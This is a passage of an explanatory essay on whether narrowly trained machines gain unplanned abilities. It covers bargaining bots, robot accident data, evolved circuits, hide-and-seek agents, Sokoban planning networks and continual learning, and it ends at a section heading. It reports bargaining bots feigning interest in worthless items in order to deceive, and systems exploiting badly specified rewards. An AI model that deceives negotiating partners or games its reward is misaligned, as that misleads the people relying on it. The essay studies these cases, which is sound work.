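In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory trained bots to bargain over books, hats and balls. The bots first learned from human negotiations and then practised against each other, with a reward for the value of what they won. Some of them drifted into garbled, repetitive English, and newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language. The bots drifted because their goal was badly specified, with no reward for readable English. The researchers therefore kept one bot's parameters fixed during practice, which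 kept the other's language closer to human speech.

But the bots did learn a tactic that nobody had programmed. They sometimes feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later "concede" it. This unplanned skill got much less attention than the gibberish. It isn't evidence of general ability, because bargaining was the one task the bots were trained for.

In a video that spread in November 2024, a small robot called Erbai asks larger robots in a Shanghai showroom whether they are working overtime, then leads about a dozen of them away. According to press reports, Erbai's maker said that this was a test arranged with the larger robots' owner, and that its engineers had supplied basic commands such as an instruction to go home. So people planned the walkout, though accounts differ on how much of the conversation they scripted. That explanation rests on the companies'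 own statements. To find out whether Erbai improvised anything, an investigator would need its software and the logs from both sets of robots.

In May 2025, another widely shared video showed an H1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, hanging from a small crane. The robot suddenly began to flail its arms and legs, dragging the stand with it while two men backed away. Some viewers described this as an attack or a rebellion. Commentators usually say that the robot's balance software reacted to the tether as though the robot were falling. That explanation is plausible but unproven, and it does not come from a published investigation. When a different H1 thrashed on a tether two months later, its owner said his team had run a whole-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground.

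Balance software moves the legs to correct a tilt. With no floor to push against, the tilt remains and the software may keep sending stronger corrections, much as a PID loop's running sum keeps growing if someone disconnects the valve. Hanging the robot up again inside a cage is an easy way to test this explanation. If it flails whenever its feet leave the ground and stops when they touch down, the cause is very probably the balance software.

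### What accident records contain

Deaths involving robots are rare, but there have been enough to show a pattern. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 by searching a national census of fatal injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless". In 32 of them, or 78%, the robot struck or otherwise touched the person while moving under its own power, which means only that its motors were on. Twenty-four of the descriptions mention maintenance, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

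The Goseong death, which happened during a check on a robot's sensor, fits this pattern closely. The first robot-related death in the United States does too. In 1979, a robot arm that retrieved parts hit a worker at a car plant. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for another 30 minutes. Layne reports that most of the incidents seemed to involve traditional industrial robots, and recommends guarding them properly and shutting off the power completely before anyone goes near them.

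The totals are less reliable than the pattern. The US workplace-safety institute NIOSH had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne, who also works at NIOSH, notes that "robot" has no unambiguous definition, that the census had no separate code for robots, and that the keyword search probably missed cases.

Injuries are much more common. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims. They defined "robot-related" broadly, and about a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, which includes straining a muscle while lifting robot parts.

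These records would be a poor way to find a machine that had learned something unexpected. Each Ohio claim has a description of one to three sentences. Suresh and colleagues could not tell from these descriptions whether the robot was in a cage in 55% of cases, or whether it was switched on in 33%. Neither they nor Layne had a category for the type of controller, its software version or whether it learned during use. If a robot that learns during use developed a new movement and broke someone's arm, the claim might record only that a robot struck the worker. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe-injury reports to the US regulator OSHA, also calls for more structured and detailed descriptions.

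An ability that hurts nobody would not appear in the records. None of the American data go past 2022, when few workplaces used robot foundation models. The records give good reason to expect that the next robot death will have an ordinary cause, but they provide very little evidence about whether any controller has gained a new skill.

### How far one surprise should move belief

Bayes' theorem can be used to compare possible causes of a surprising event. Each explanation becomes more or less credible depending on how likely the event would be if that explanation were true, compared with the others. The numbers in the following example are invented.

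On the Friday before a holiday weekend, the climate optimiser cools the greenhouse by 3 °C, so the fruit ripens more slowly while half the pickers are away. Nobody gave the optimiser the staff rota, and the grower wonders whether it has become intelligent enough to plan around people.

Suppose that before that Friday, the grower would have put the chance that the optimiser had general ability at 1 in 10,000. If it did, the grower thinks it had a 50% chance of taking this action. Ordinary causes had a 2% chance of producing the same action: 1% for a faulty sensor, 0.7% for narrow learning, and 0.3% for a colleague who changed the setting and forgot to mention it. Narrow learning here means the optimiser has learned a link between certain dates and unpicked fruit, without any wider understanding of staffing.

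| Explanation | Chance beforehand that it would apply and produce the cooling | Chance after the cooling |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.01% × 0.5 = 0.005% | 0.25% |
| Faulty sensor | 1% | 49.9% |
| Narrow learning | 0.7% | 34.9% |
| Colleague's change | 0.3% | 15.0% |

The last column shows each chance divided by their total, 2.005%. The grower's estimate of the chance that the optimiser has general ability should rise 25-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400. A faulty sensor is still about 200 times more likely as an explanation.

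If a second thermometer and the access logs then rule out the sensor and the colleague as explanations, the probability of general ability rises to about 0.7%, and nearly all the rest goes to narrow learning. Seeing the same cooling before the next holiday wouldn't help much to distinguish these two explanations, because we would expect it under either one.

A test of transfer would help far more. The grower could connect new outputs to the optimiser and give it three unfamiliar jobs: planning a delivery, diagnosing a pump and deciding when to buy gas. Suppose a general system would pass all three 80% of the time and a narrow one 0.1% of the time. If the optimiser passes, the odds that it is general rather than narrow become 0.005 × 0.8 to 0.7 × 0.001, or nearly 6 to 1, which puts the chance of general ability at about 85%. But a grower who started at 1 in a million would only reach about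 5% on the same evidence, and would want more tests.

The starting figure should depend on what is inside the machine. It should be almost zero for the heating loop and much higher for the picking robot's foundation model, at least for latent abilities.

News stories are also a biased sample, because people choose which events to share. About 5 million industrial robots are in operation. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per day of a fault that looked deliberate, there would be about five such faults every day. If someone films one, viewers who don't know about the millions of robots that ran normally that day will find it much more significant than it is.

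### Why one task says little about breadth

The three-job test could still mislead, because skills that occur together in people may not do so in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that intelligence has too many dimensions to measure on a single scale. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman skill at some tasks with failures at others that seem trivial to people. They call this "strange intelligence" and conclude that success or failure on one kind of task is weak evidence of how broad a system's abilities are overall.

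Their example of a misleading success is the IQ test. Language models can score above the human average, but the scores are informative only because, in people, skill at such puzzles may go along with other abilities. Nobody has shown that this holds for machines. If the optimiser plans an excellent picking rota, the grower can't assume it could also take a phone message, as they reasonably could with a new employee at the greenhouse.

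Failures can mislead in the same way. Researchers can make an image classifier badly misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. They also answer critics who take these errors as proof that such systems understand nothing, pointing out that nobody treats optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. A picking robot might likewise be unable to count crates but still be able to diagnose pumps and plan deliveries.

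A system can also fail because the test doesn't suit its equipment. An autonomous car would do badly in a chess tournament partly because it has no way to submit a move. If the climate optimiser fails to plan a delivery, the tester may have connected the new outputs badly. The tester should first confirm that a system known to have the skill can pass the test using the same connections.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and say that there is no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence, because any way of weighting the possible tasks would be arbitrary. They are probably right about borderline cases, but a controller that succeeds only at heating greenhouses is narrow on any sensible weighting, and one that also handled pumps, deliveries, contracts and crossword puzzles would be much broader on nearly all of them. For anything in between, a tester can choose a wide range of tasks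 beforehand and publish every result, so that readers can apply their own weights.

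## Experiments on agents trained for one task

Researchers in a laboratory can save a copy of a system at every stage of its training, repeat the training from scratch and examine how the trained system works. A grower whose greenhouse system behaves strangely usually can't. Several groups have done this with systems that were trained towards a single goal and ended up doing something nobody had specified. The earliest of these systems did their job in surprising ways. Later ones learned skills that weren't part of their goal, such as using tools or planning ahead.

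### Circuits that exploited their surroundings

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that a computer program designed by trial and error on a real chip. Software can rewire the cells of this chip, a field-programmable gate array. Thompson used 100 of its 4,096 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits set their functions and connections. The circuit had to produce one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone, without a clock. Each cell responds within 5 nanoseconds, but one cycle of even the faster tone lasts 20,000 times as long.

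The program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program made the other 49 by combining and randomly altering strings, favoring high scorers. After 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials over two to three weeks, the circuit separated the tones with no visible error.

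Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit could also sort tones it had never received, as long as they were above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz. It worked perfectly only within the 10 °C range of temperatures in which it had evolved, and made errors when Thompson took it outside that range by using a light bulb and opening the laboratory windows. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there. Thompson had planned for the circuit to sort tones, though the way it did so was a surprise.

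In another experiment, the search sometimes produced a radio receiver instead of the oscillator the experimenter wanted. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell gave some credit for a strong output signal even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. But some circuits scored well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board serving as the aerial. The signals were steady enough to pass because the test sampled the output for only two milliseconds.

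The search built a radio receiver, a kind of sensor nobody had asked for, because its goal was badly specified. The receiver was useless as an oscillator. Other circuits did oscillate, but they stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly produce a new sensor in this way, because a simulated circuit responds only to influences the programmer included. Software controllers have a similar limit. The greenhouse's climate optimiser, for example, receives only the numbers its sensors send, but it could still exploit physical side effects that change those numbers. If damp air fogged the grading camera's lens and blurred tomatoes got higher grades, the optimiser might learn to keep the air damp.

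### Skills that the reward did not mention

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders received a reward of +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents could move boxes and ramps around the play area and lock them in place, but they received no reward for touching them.

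After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to climb in with ramps, and within 10 million more the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after that. But by 380 million games, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then riding the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking up all the boxes first. The seekers could ride a box only because the simulator let agents move even when they weren't standing on the floor.

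The skills kept developing because each team's progress made the other team's task harder. Most plants have no opponent that adapts in this way. Variety also mattered, since fewer stages appeared when the researchers randomised the layouts less.

The agents' unplanned skill at using tools helped them only modestly on other tasks in a similar simulated world. Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek players further on tests of memory for hidden objects, navigation and construction. On several tests, these players learned faster or finished with higher scores than agents that started from scratch, but the differences were "not drastic".

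*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that manipulated the cube with a five-fingered robot hand and adapted even while its parameters were frozen. An ordinary solver program supplied the sequence of moves, and the network only had to carry them out. The network trained entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of roughly 13,000 years, under conditions that the training program varied more widely as the network improved. The real hand solved a fully scrambled cube in about a fifth of attempts.

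The network also had a memory that carried information from one moment to the next. No single way of moving the fingers suited every simulated hand and cube, so it helped to work out the properties of the current ones during the trial. Akkaya and colleagues claimed that the network had learned to do this, and called it "emergent meta-learning". When they erased the memory partway through simulated trials, the next few flips of the cube took longer and then the speed recovered, which supports their claim. A checksum of a frozen model's parameters can therefore miss a change in its behaviour, although here the network was only adjusting to one hand and one cube.

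### Planning inside a puzzle-playing network

The best evidence that training on one task can produce an ability nobody specified comes from experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, and playing well depends on thinking ahead.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network on 900,000 levels of a game, each with four boxes, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of unseen levels. With seven boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5%. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, as one would expect if it used the time to plan. But a large collection of rules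 of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

To distinguish these explanations, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design after 250 million steps of training. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. They tested whether those numbers contained a plan:

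1. They let the agent play 3,000 games and recorded the numbers at each step.
2. They labelled every square with what happened there later in the game: the direction in which the agent next pushed a box off it, or "never".
3. They trained a probe to predict the label from the square's 32 numbers. For each of the five possible labels, the probe multiplies the numbers by 32 weights and adds up the results, and the label with the highest total is its prediction.
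4. They tested the probe on 1,000 new games, and compared it with a similar probe that saw only the board.

The probe that read the network's activity did far better than the one that read the board. The better probe had only 160 weights, so it was too simple to have worked out the moves itself. The predictions for separate squares joined up into routes from boxes to targets. In some games, the network began with an obvious route and replaced it after finding it blocked. The predicted routes became more accurate when the agent had to stand still while the network kept computing.

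To find out whether the network used this information, Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. To make the network treat a square as having a certain label, they added that label's weights, *w*, to the square's numbers, *g*:

g′ = g + w

This raises the label's total by the sum of its squared weights. Suppose the total is 3 for "right" and 1 for "never", and the squared weights for "never" add up to 4. The change raises the total for "never" to 5. If the total for "right" stays close to 3, the probe's output is now "never".

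The researchers added the "never" weights along the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for the direction that led along it. When they changed the last layer this way, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for similar-sized changes based on random probes. The network was therefore using the plan to choose its moves, since the intervention should have had little effect if the numbers they changed had merely reflected a decision made elsewhere in the network.

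*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other games. Giving it six steps to think before it moved removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to give itself more time to plan. An engineer who saw a factory machine do this would reasonably suspect a fault.

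Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Of the network's 96 channels (each a grid with one number per square), 59 hold parts of the plan. Erasing what those channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The network extends routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the route and erases it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

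The weights that extend a route encode how each push changes a box's position, so they are part of a world model, which the network learned without anyone giving it one. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 let a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same main features.

The 2025 paper concludes that the network is a mesa-optimiser, the kind of model that Hubinger and colleagues had predicted in 2019. Whether it is one depends on what counts as optimisation. In 2024, several of the same researchers had concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. In the mechanism they later found, pieces of route compete, and a shorter path tends to win because it joins up first. This is planning, but it matches less closely the idea of a system that scores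 its options against an internal goal.

It's also debatable whether the network learned to plan without anyone intending it. Guez and colleagues never specified a planning method, but they were investigating whether planning would appear, and they chose a network that could repeat its calculations several times before each move. A company that trained the same network just to move boxes could have produced the same planner without knowing it.

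The ability remained narrow. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage so that it could play on boards of any size. The modified network solved only 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions. It also failed on simple zigzag levels of 16 × 16 squares or more, however much computing time it had. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in an agent that played a small version of Pac-Man, but they had trained that agent separately. They regard it as an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

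### Variety and sudden abilities

The amount of variety in training can determine whether a model learns a method or just a set of answers. Raventós and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In each task, a hidden rule turned inputs into outputs, and the model had to predict the next output after seeing some examples. They kept training fixed at 128 million sequences and changed only the number of different rules.

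When trained on up to about 64 rules, the model performed almost perfectly on those rules but could not solve new ones. It behaved as though it was identifying which of the familiar rules it had been given. When trained on many more, it began to solve new rules from the examples alone. In a set of smaller models, this change came at about 2,900 rules, and four times as much training made little difference to the number needed.

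The figure of 2,900 applies to one small, artificial problem, and there is no reason to expect a controller to change at the same number. The new rules were also of the same mathematical kind as the old ones. But the result makes it less plausible that a machine would become general simply by doing one job for long enough.

Another question is whether new abilities arrive suddenly. The Center for AI Policy's *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* (2024) calls behaviour emergent when a significant new capability appears suddenly after a small, gradual change. It warns policymakers to expect new kinds of abilities as AI systems advance. Much of the debate goes back to 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small language models did little better than chance and larger ones did well.

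The following year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, and errors are independent, its score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. If it got partial credit for each correct digit, the improvement would look smooth.

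The dispute continued in 2024, when Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models do no better than chance on some tasks until their general prediction error falls below a threshold, even under smoother scoring. Both sides may be right about different tasks. Smooth progress could still feel like a leap to a plant owner, because a robot that has to get five steps right is useless until it gets nearly all of them right. Scoring each step separately would give the owner more warning.

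Wei and Schaeffer were arguing about how models of different sizes differ. A frozen model won't make such a leap while in use, but the greenhouse's picking robot might if its supplier replaced its model with a larger one. Abrupt changes can also happen within one network during training. The Center for AI Policy gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that rapidly learned the importance of king safety after 32,000 training steps. That is closer to what might happen in an online learner, though AlphaZero's new skill was still about chess.

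### Could a plant controller do the same?

A controller could plausibly learn to plan, because planning is useful in a greenhouse. Heat takes hours to build up and a frost can kill the crop, so some mistakes can't be undone, like getting a box stuck in a corner. But learning to plan on the job could take a very long time. If the climate optimiser makes one decision a minute, it would need about 476 years to match the 250 million steps of practice that Bush and colleagues gave their network.

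Faster machines get more practice. A robot arm that made ten decisions a second, and learned from all of them, would reach 250 million in under ten months. But most of those decisions would be nearly identical, while the Sokoban networks trained on hundreds of thousands of different levels. When Guez and colleagues trained networks on only 1,000 levels, they did worse even on those levels than networks trained on the larger set, probably because they had fewer easy levels to learn from first.

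Simulation removes both limits, because a developer can give a controller centuries of varied practice before delivery, as OpenAI did with the robot hand. If a plant controller does learn to plan, it will probably do so before it is installed.

To check whether the climate optimiser plans, an engineer could adapt the Sokoban methods and probe its activity each morning for the set point it will choose that afternoon. The engineer should compare this probe with one given only the optimiser's sensor readings and weather forecast, since these alone may predict the set point well. If editing the activity that represents the afternoon's set point also changes the morning's heating to suit, the optimiser is probably acting on a plan.

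This would be harder than in Sokoban, where each square of the board has its own place in the network. The researchers therefore knew where to look, and they also knew what to look for. A probe trained to find afternoon set points would miss a plan about anything else.

None of these experiments found competence at many unlike tasks, but most could hardly have detected it. Thompson's circuit had a single output wire, and the Sokoban agents could only move in four directions. Baker and colleagues did test for transfer, but only on tasks involving similar objects in a similar simulated world. Even so, these systems are unlikely to have had undetected broader abilities, given how they were made. The circuit had only 1,800 bits of storage. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied had 1.29 million parameters, but it had trained only on pushing boxes.

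## Experiments on machines that go on learning after installation

Researchers examined the Sokoban networks after training had ended, but the greenhouse's climate optimiser keeps updating its parameters while it works. Three winters of this could broaden its abilities, narrow them to whatever it did most recently, or leave it barely able to learn.

Developers usually freeze a network before they put it to use, so it stops learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, explain that continuing to train the same network on new data usually works badly. Developers with a lot of new data most often discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together.

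### Forgetting the old job

A network keeps everything it has learned in one set of parameters, so learning a new task can overwrite an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a model with just two parameters is enough to show it. Suppose the climate optimiser predicts how many degrees per hour the greenhouse loses on a cold night:

cooling = a × cold + b × screen

Here "cold" is 1 on a cold night, and "screen" is 1 when an insulating screen covers the crop and 0 when it doesn't. The parameters a and b both start at zero. For the first half of the winter the screen is always closed, and the greenhouse loses 2 °C an hour. Nothing in the data separates the two effects, so training raises a and b equally, to 1 each.

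Then the screen jams open, and the greenhouse loses 3 °C an hour. Training raises *a* to 3 but leaves *b* at 1, because the formula now multiplies *b* by zero. When someone repairs the screen, the optimiser predicts a loss of 3 + 1 = 4 °C an hour. The true figure is 2 °C, which it predicted correctly under the same conditions a few weeks earlier.

The values a = 3 and b = −1 would have been right in both situations. Training would have found them if the optimiser had saved some early records and mixed them with the new ones, a remedy called experience replay.

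Researchers disagree about how badly forgetting affects robot foundation models. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports that real robots forget severely when they learn one job after another, unlike in simulation, and that the outcome depends heavily on how the trainers set up replay. But *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) claims the opposite in its title, and *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) calls such models natural continual learners when they train by reinforcement learning on their own latest attempts. Even a robot that forgot nothing would gain new skills only as fast as people gave it new jobs to learn.

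### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also get worse at learning new things, which Dohare and colleagues call loss of plasticity. To measure it, they needed a long series of equally difficult tasks, so they paired up 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones.

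On early tasks, the network correctly classified up to 88% of the new images. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which only adds up weighted pixel values, and with some settings it did worse. Adjusting the learning rate changed when the decline happened but didn't prevent it.

Another of their experiments is closer to industrial control. They used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated ant-like robot to walk forwards. When they changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, a standard training method did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the robot was failing every time.

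A robot arm that learned from ten decisions a second would reach 20 million decisions in 23 days, while the climate optimiser, at one decision a minute, would need 38 years. The point of collapse would vary between systems, so these figures aren't predictions. But the experiment shows that a learning controller can deteriorate even if its job never changes.

In the worn-out networks, the weights had often grown and many units, the small calculations that make up a network, had stopped responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If it outputs zero for every example, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the error, so training doesn't change them and the unit usually stays inactive, or dead. In one experiment with handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units died over 800 tasks.

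Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives the least useful units a fresh start. For each unit, the program keeps a running score, *u*:

new u = 0.99 × old u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here *h* is the unit's output, and the sum adds up the sizes of the weights on its outgoing connections. If a unit outputs 2 and those sizes add up to 3, its score moves towards 6. A dead unit's score decays towards zero. The program gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. It protects the new unit for a fixed number of updates, since otherwise its low score would get it replaced again. In one network, the program replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates.

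With this change, the network kept learning new image pairs well throughout 5,000 tasks. The simulated robot, which also had a small penalty on large weights, kept improving throughout 50 million steps. But random fresh starts only preserve the capacity to learn. An optimiser that used them could adapt to its tenth winter as readily as its first, but it would still have no data about deliveries or pumps.

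Later work gives clearer evidence for the problem than for continual backpropagation as a remedy. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that continual backpropagation generally did no better than an ordinary method on a set of simulated robots, and suggests that stability was the real bottleneck there. *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (Künzel, Jaziri and Ramesh, 2025) reports that a method that needs less computation matches or beats the leading ones on the same image-pair test. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of about fifty remedies, recommends starting with standard normalisation, which rescales the signals or weights inside a network. Dohare and colleagues had found that one form of normalisation made the loss of plasticity worse, though they tested it on handwritten digits rather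 than reinforcement learning.

Reducing forgetting in a network can also make it less able to learn. One well-known method, elastic weight consolidation, discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. *NeuMoSync* (2026) reports that networks trained this way lose significant plasticity.

### Does size help?

Larger networks seem to keep their ability to learn for longer. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of each, starting with English and Chinese, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy. Hernandez-Garcia also worked on the 2024 experiments, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

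All eight models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. With P for the number of parameters (excluding the table that represents the vocabulary), the decline began after about T turns of 5 billion tokens:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a billion-parameter model. This prediction is extrapolated from much smaller models, some of which fit the formula poorly, and the measured effects were small.

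Before the decline, continued training made the larger models slightly better at learning Vietnamese, a language they had not been trained on. The biggest improved by more than 1.5% on the researchers' measure, and one with 53 million parameters by about 0.5%. But each cycle contained 40 billion tokens of deliberately varied text, and the new task was still to learn a language. No experiment on large models in 2026 appears to have found a similar gain from a repetitive stream of data.

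### Robots that practise at work

Several groups have improved robot foundation models with experience from the robots' own work. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence did this for folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso:

1. The robots attempt the job. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
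2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the job is done.
3. A program uses these predictions to label each action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether it led to enough progress.
4. The robot model trains on all the attempts with their labels. At work it receives the label "positive", which steers it towards actions of the kind that led to good progress.

Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and the harder laundry job. It could also correct a specific error. A robot that had often folded a shirt with the collar facing down got it right 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

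Two projects used larger fleets. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared model on eight jobs, including restocking shelves and brewing tea. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes robots that saved successful attempts in a shared collection. Whenever a robot failed, the training program searched the collection for attempts that had passed through a similar situation and trained on those more often.

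| Project | Experience used | What training changed | Result on the practised jobs | Unpractised jobs in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Two rounds per job: 300 attempts a round for T-shirts, 960 for boxes | The robot model, restarted each round from the same pre-trained copy | Successes per hour up 50% for T-shirts and doubled for boxes | None |
| Wang and colleagues | About 60 robot-hours from 16 robots | During practice, only the part that generates movements | Average score up from 0.88 to 0.95 | None |
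| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Attempts by up to 96 robots | A separate version of the model for each of five jobs | Average success up from 81% to 97% | None |

These are large improvements in reliability, but they aren't evidence of broader ability. The 96-robot project tested its models on two robots that had supplied no training data, which shows that the skill transfers to other machines of the same type. But nobody checked whether learning to pack phones had made a robot any better at folding shirts.

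The training methods also make it harder for unexpected abilities to build up gradually. Amin and colleagues kept the data from every round but started each round's training from the pre-trained copy, because this helped to prevent drift. Wang and colleagues froze the part of the model that handles images and language, which protects its broad knowledge but also limits what practice can add. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) introduced a method for the most delicate parts of a job, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. According to *Learning from Fleet Experience*, this method trains a small add-on while the foundation model stays frozen.

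There were also signs that learning could make a model more specialized. At an earlier stage of the 96-robot project, the model learned from people's corrections of the robots' mistakes. On the three harder jobs, learning from corrections to only one robot could make the model worse at the same job on other robots. The researchers suspect that it had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Later, when the robots learned from their own attempts, learning from a fleet of eight still made the model worse at two jobs. If a grower has only one picking robot, its model will probably become more specialized before it becomes more general.

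### Gaining reach without changing a parameter

Forgetting and loss of plasticity both come from changing a network's parameters. A frozen model can avoid them and still become able to do more, through a growing memory or a connection to a new tool. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention a familiar example of growing memory, in which programs that write software adapt to unfamiliar code by reading long prompts, with no change to their weights.

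Suppose the greenhouse's picking robot can save notes and read them later. After a year, it has 2,000 notes about where the crates go, which door sticks and what the pump sounds like just before it fails. It can now warn the grower about the pump, although its parameters haven't changed. Or the grower might connect the model to the purchasing software so that it can reorder crates, and find that it can also decide when to buy gas, which the grower hadn't planned.

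To find out where such a skill came from, the grower can take a copy of the model saved at delivery and give it today's notes, then today's tools, then both. If the copy shows the skill with the notes alone, the skill came through memory. If it fails even with both, either the skill depends on changes to the model's parameters or the test left out some other part of the system.

Memory only helps a model that can find the right note, interpret it and act on it. So notes and tools will probably bring out abilities the model already has more often than they create new ones, though the two can be hard to tell apart. A robot that repairs pumps by following 50 pages of its own notes has a skill that neither the model nor the notes could provide alone, and if no one asked it to learn about pumps, that skill was unplanned.

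### What would overturn this picture

The most important result would be a system that became capable of a much wider range of tasks by practising one repetitive job. To show this, researchers could use the transfer test from the four checks, giving unrelated tasks to copies of the system saved before and after the practice. They would need to keep its memory and tools the same, add no varied data from elsewhere, and repeat the experiment on several machines.

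Suppose a laundry robot could do 10 of 50 jobs it had never practised, and then, after a year of folding shirts, could do 30 of them. This would be ordinary transfer between similar tasks if the 20 new jobs all involved towels and bedsheets, but strong evidence that a narrow job can produce general ability if they included wiring a plug and sorting post.

A first version of this experiment should be fairly easy to run. Amin and colleagues note that, even before practice, their model could do many jobs beyond the ones they scored, so they could test the versions from before and after practice on those other jobs. Even a small gain would be informative if it kept recurring, because we would expect catastrophic forgetting to cause a loss.

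## Experiments on general robot models given narrow jobs

A machine can also arrive with abilities its owner doesn't know about, like the picking robot that could already stack crates. Finding them takes a different kind of experiment, one that tests what the model learned from the developer's training and how much of that remains once the model has a narrow job.

### How developers build and adapt these models

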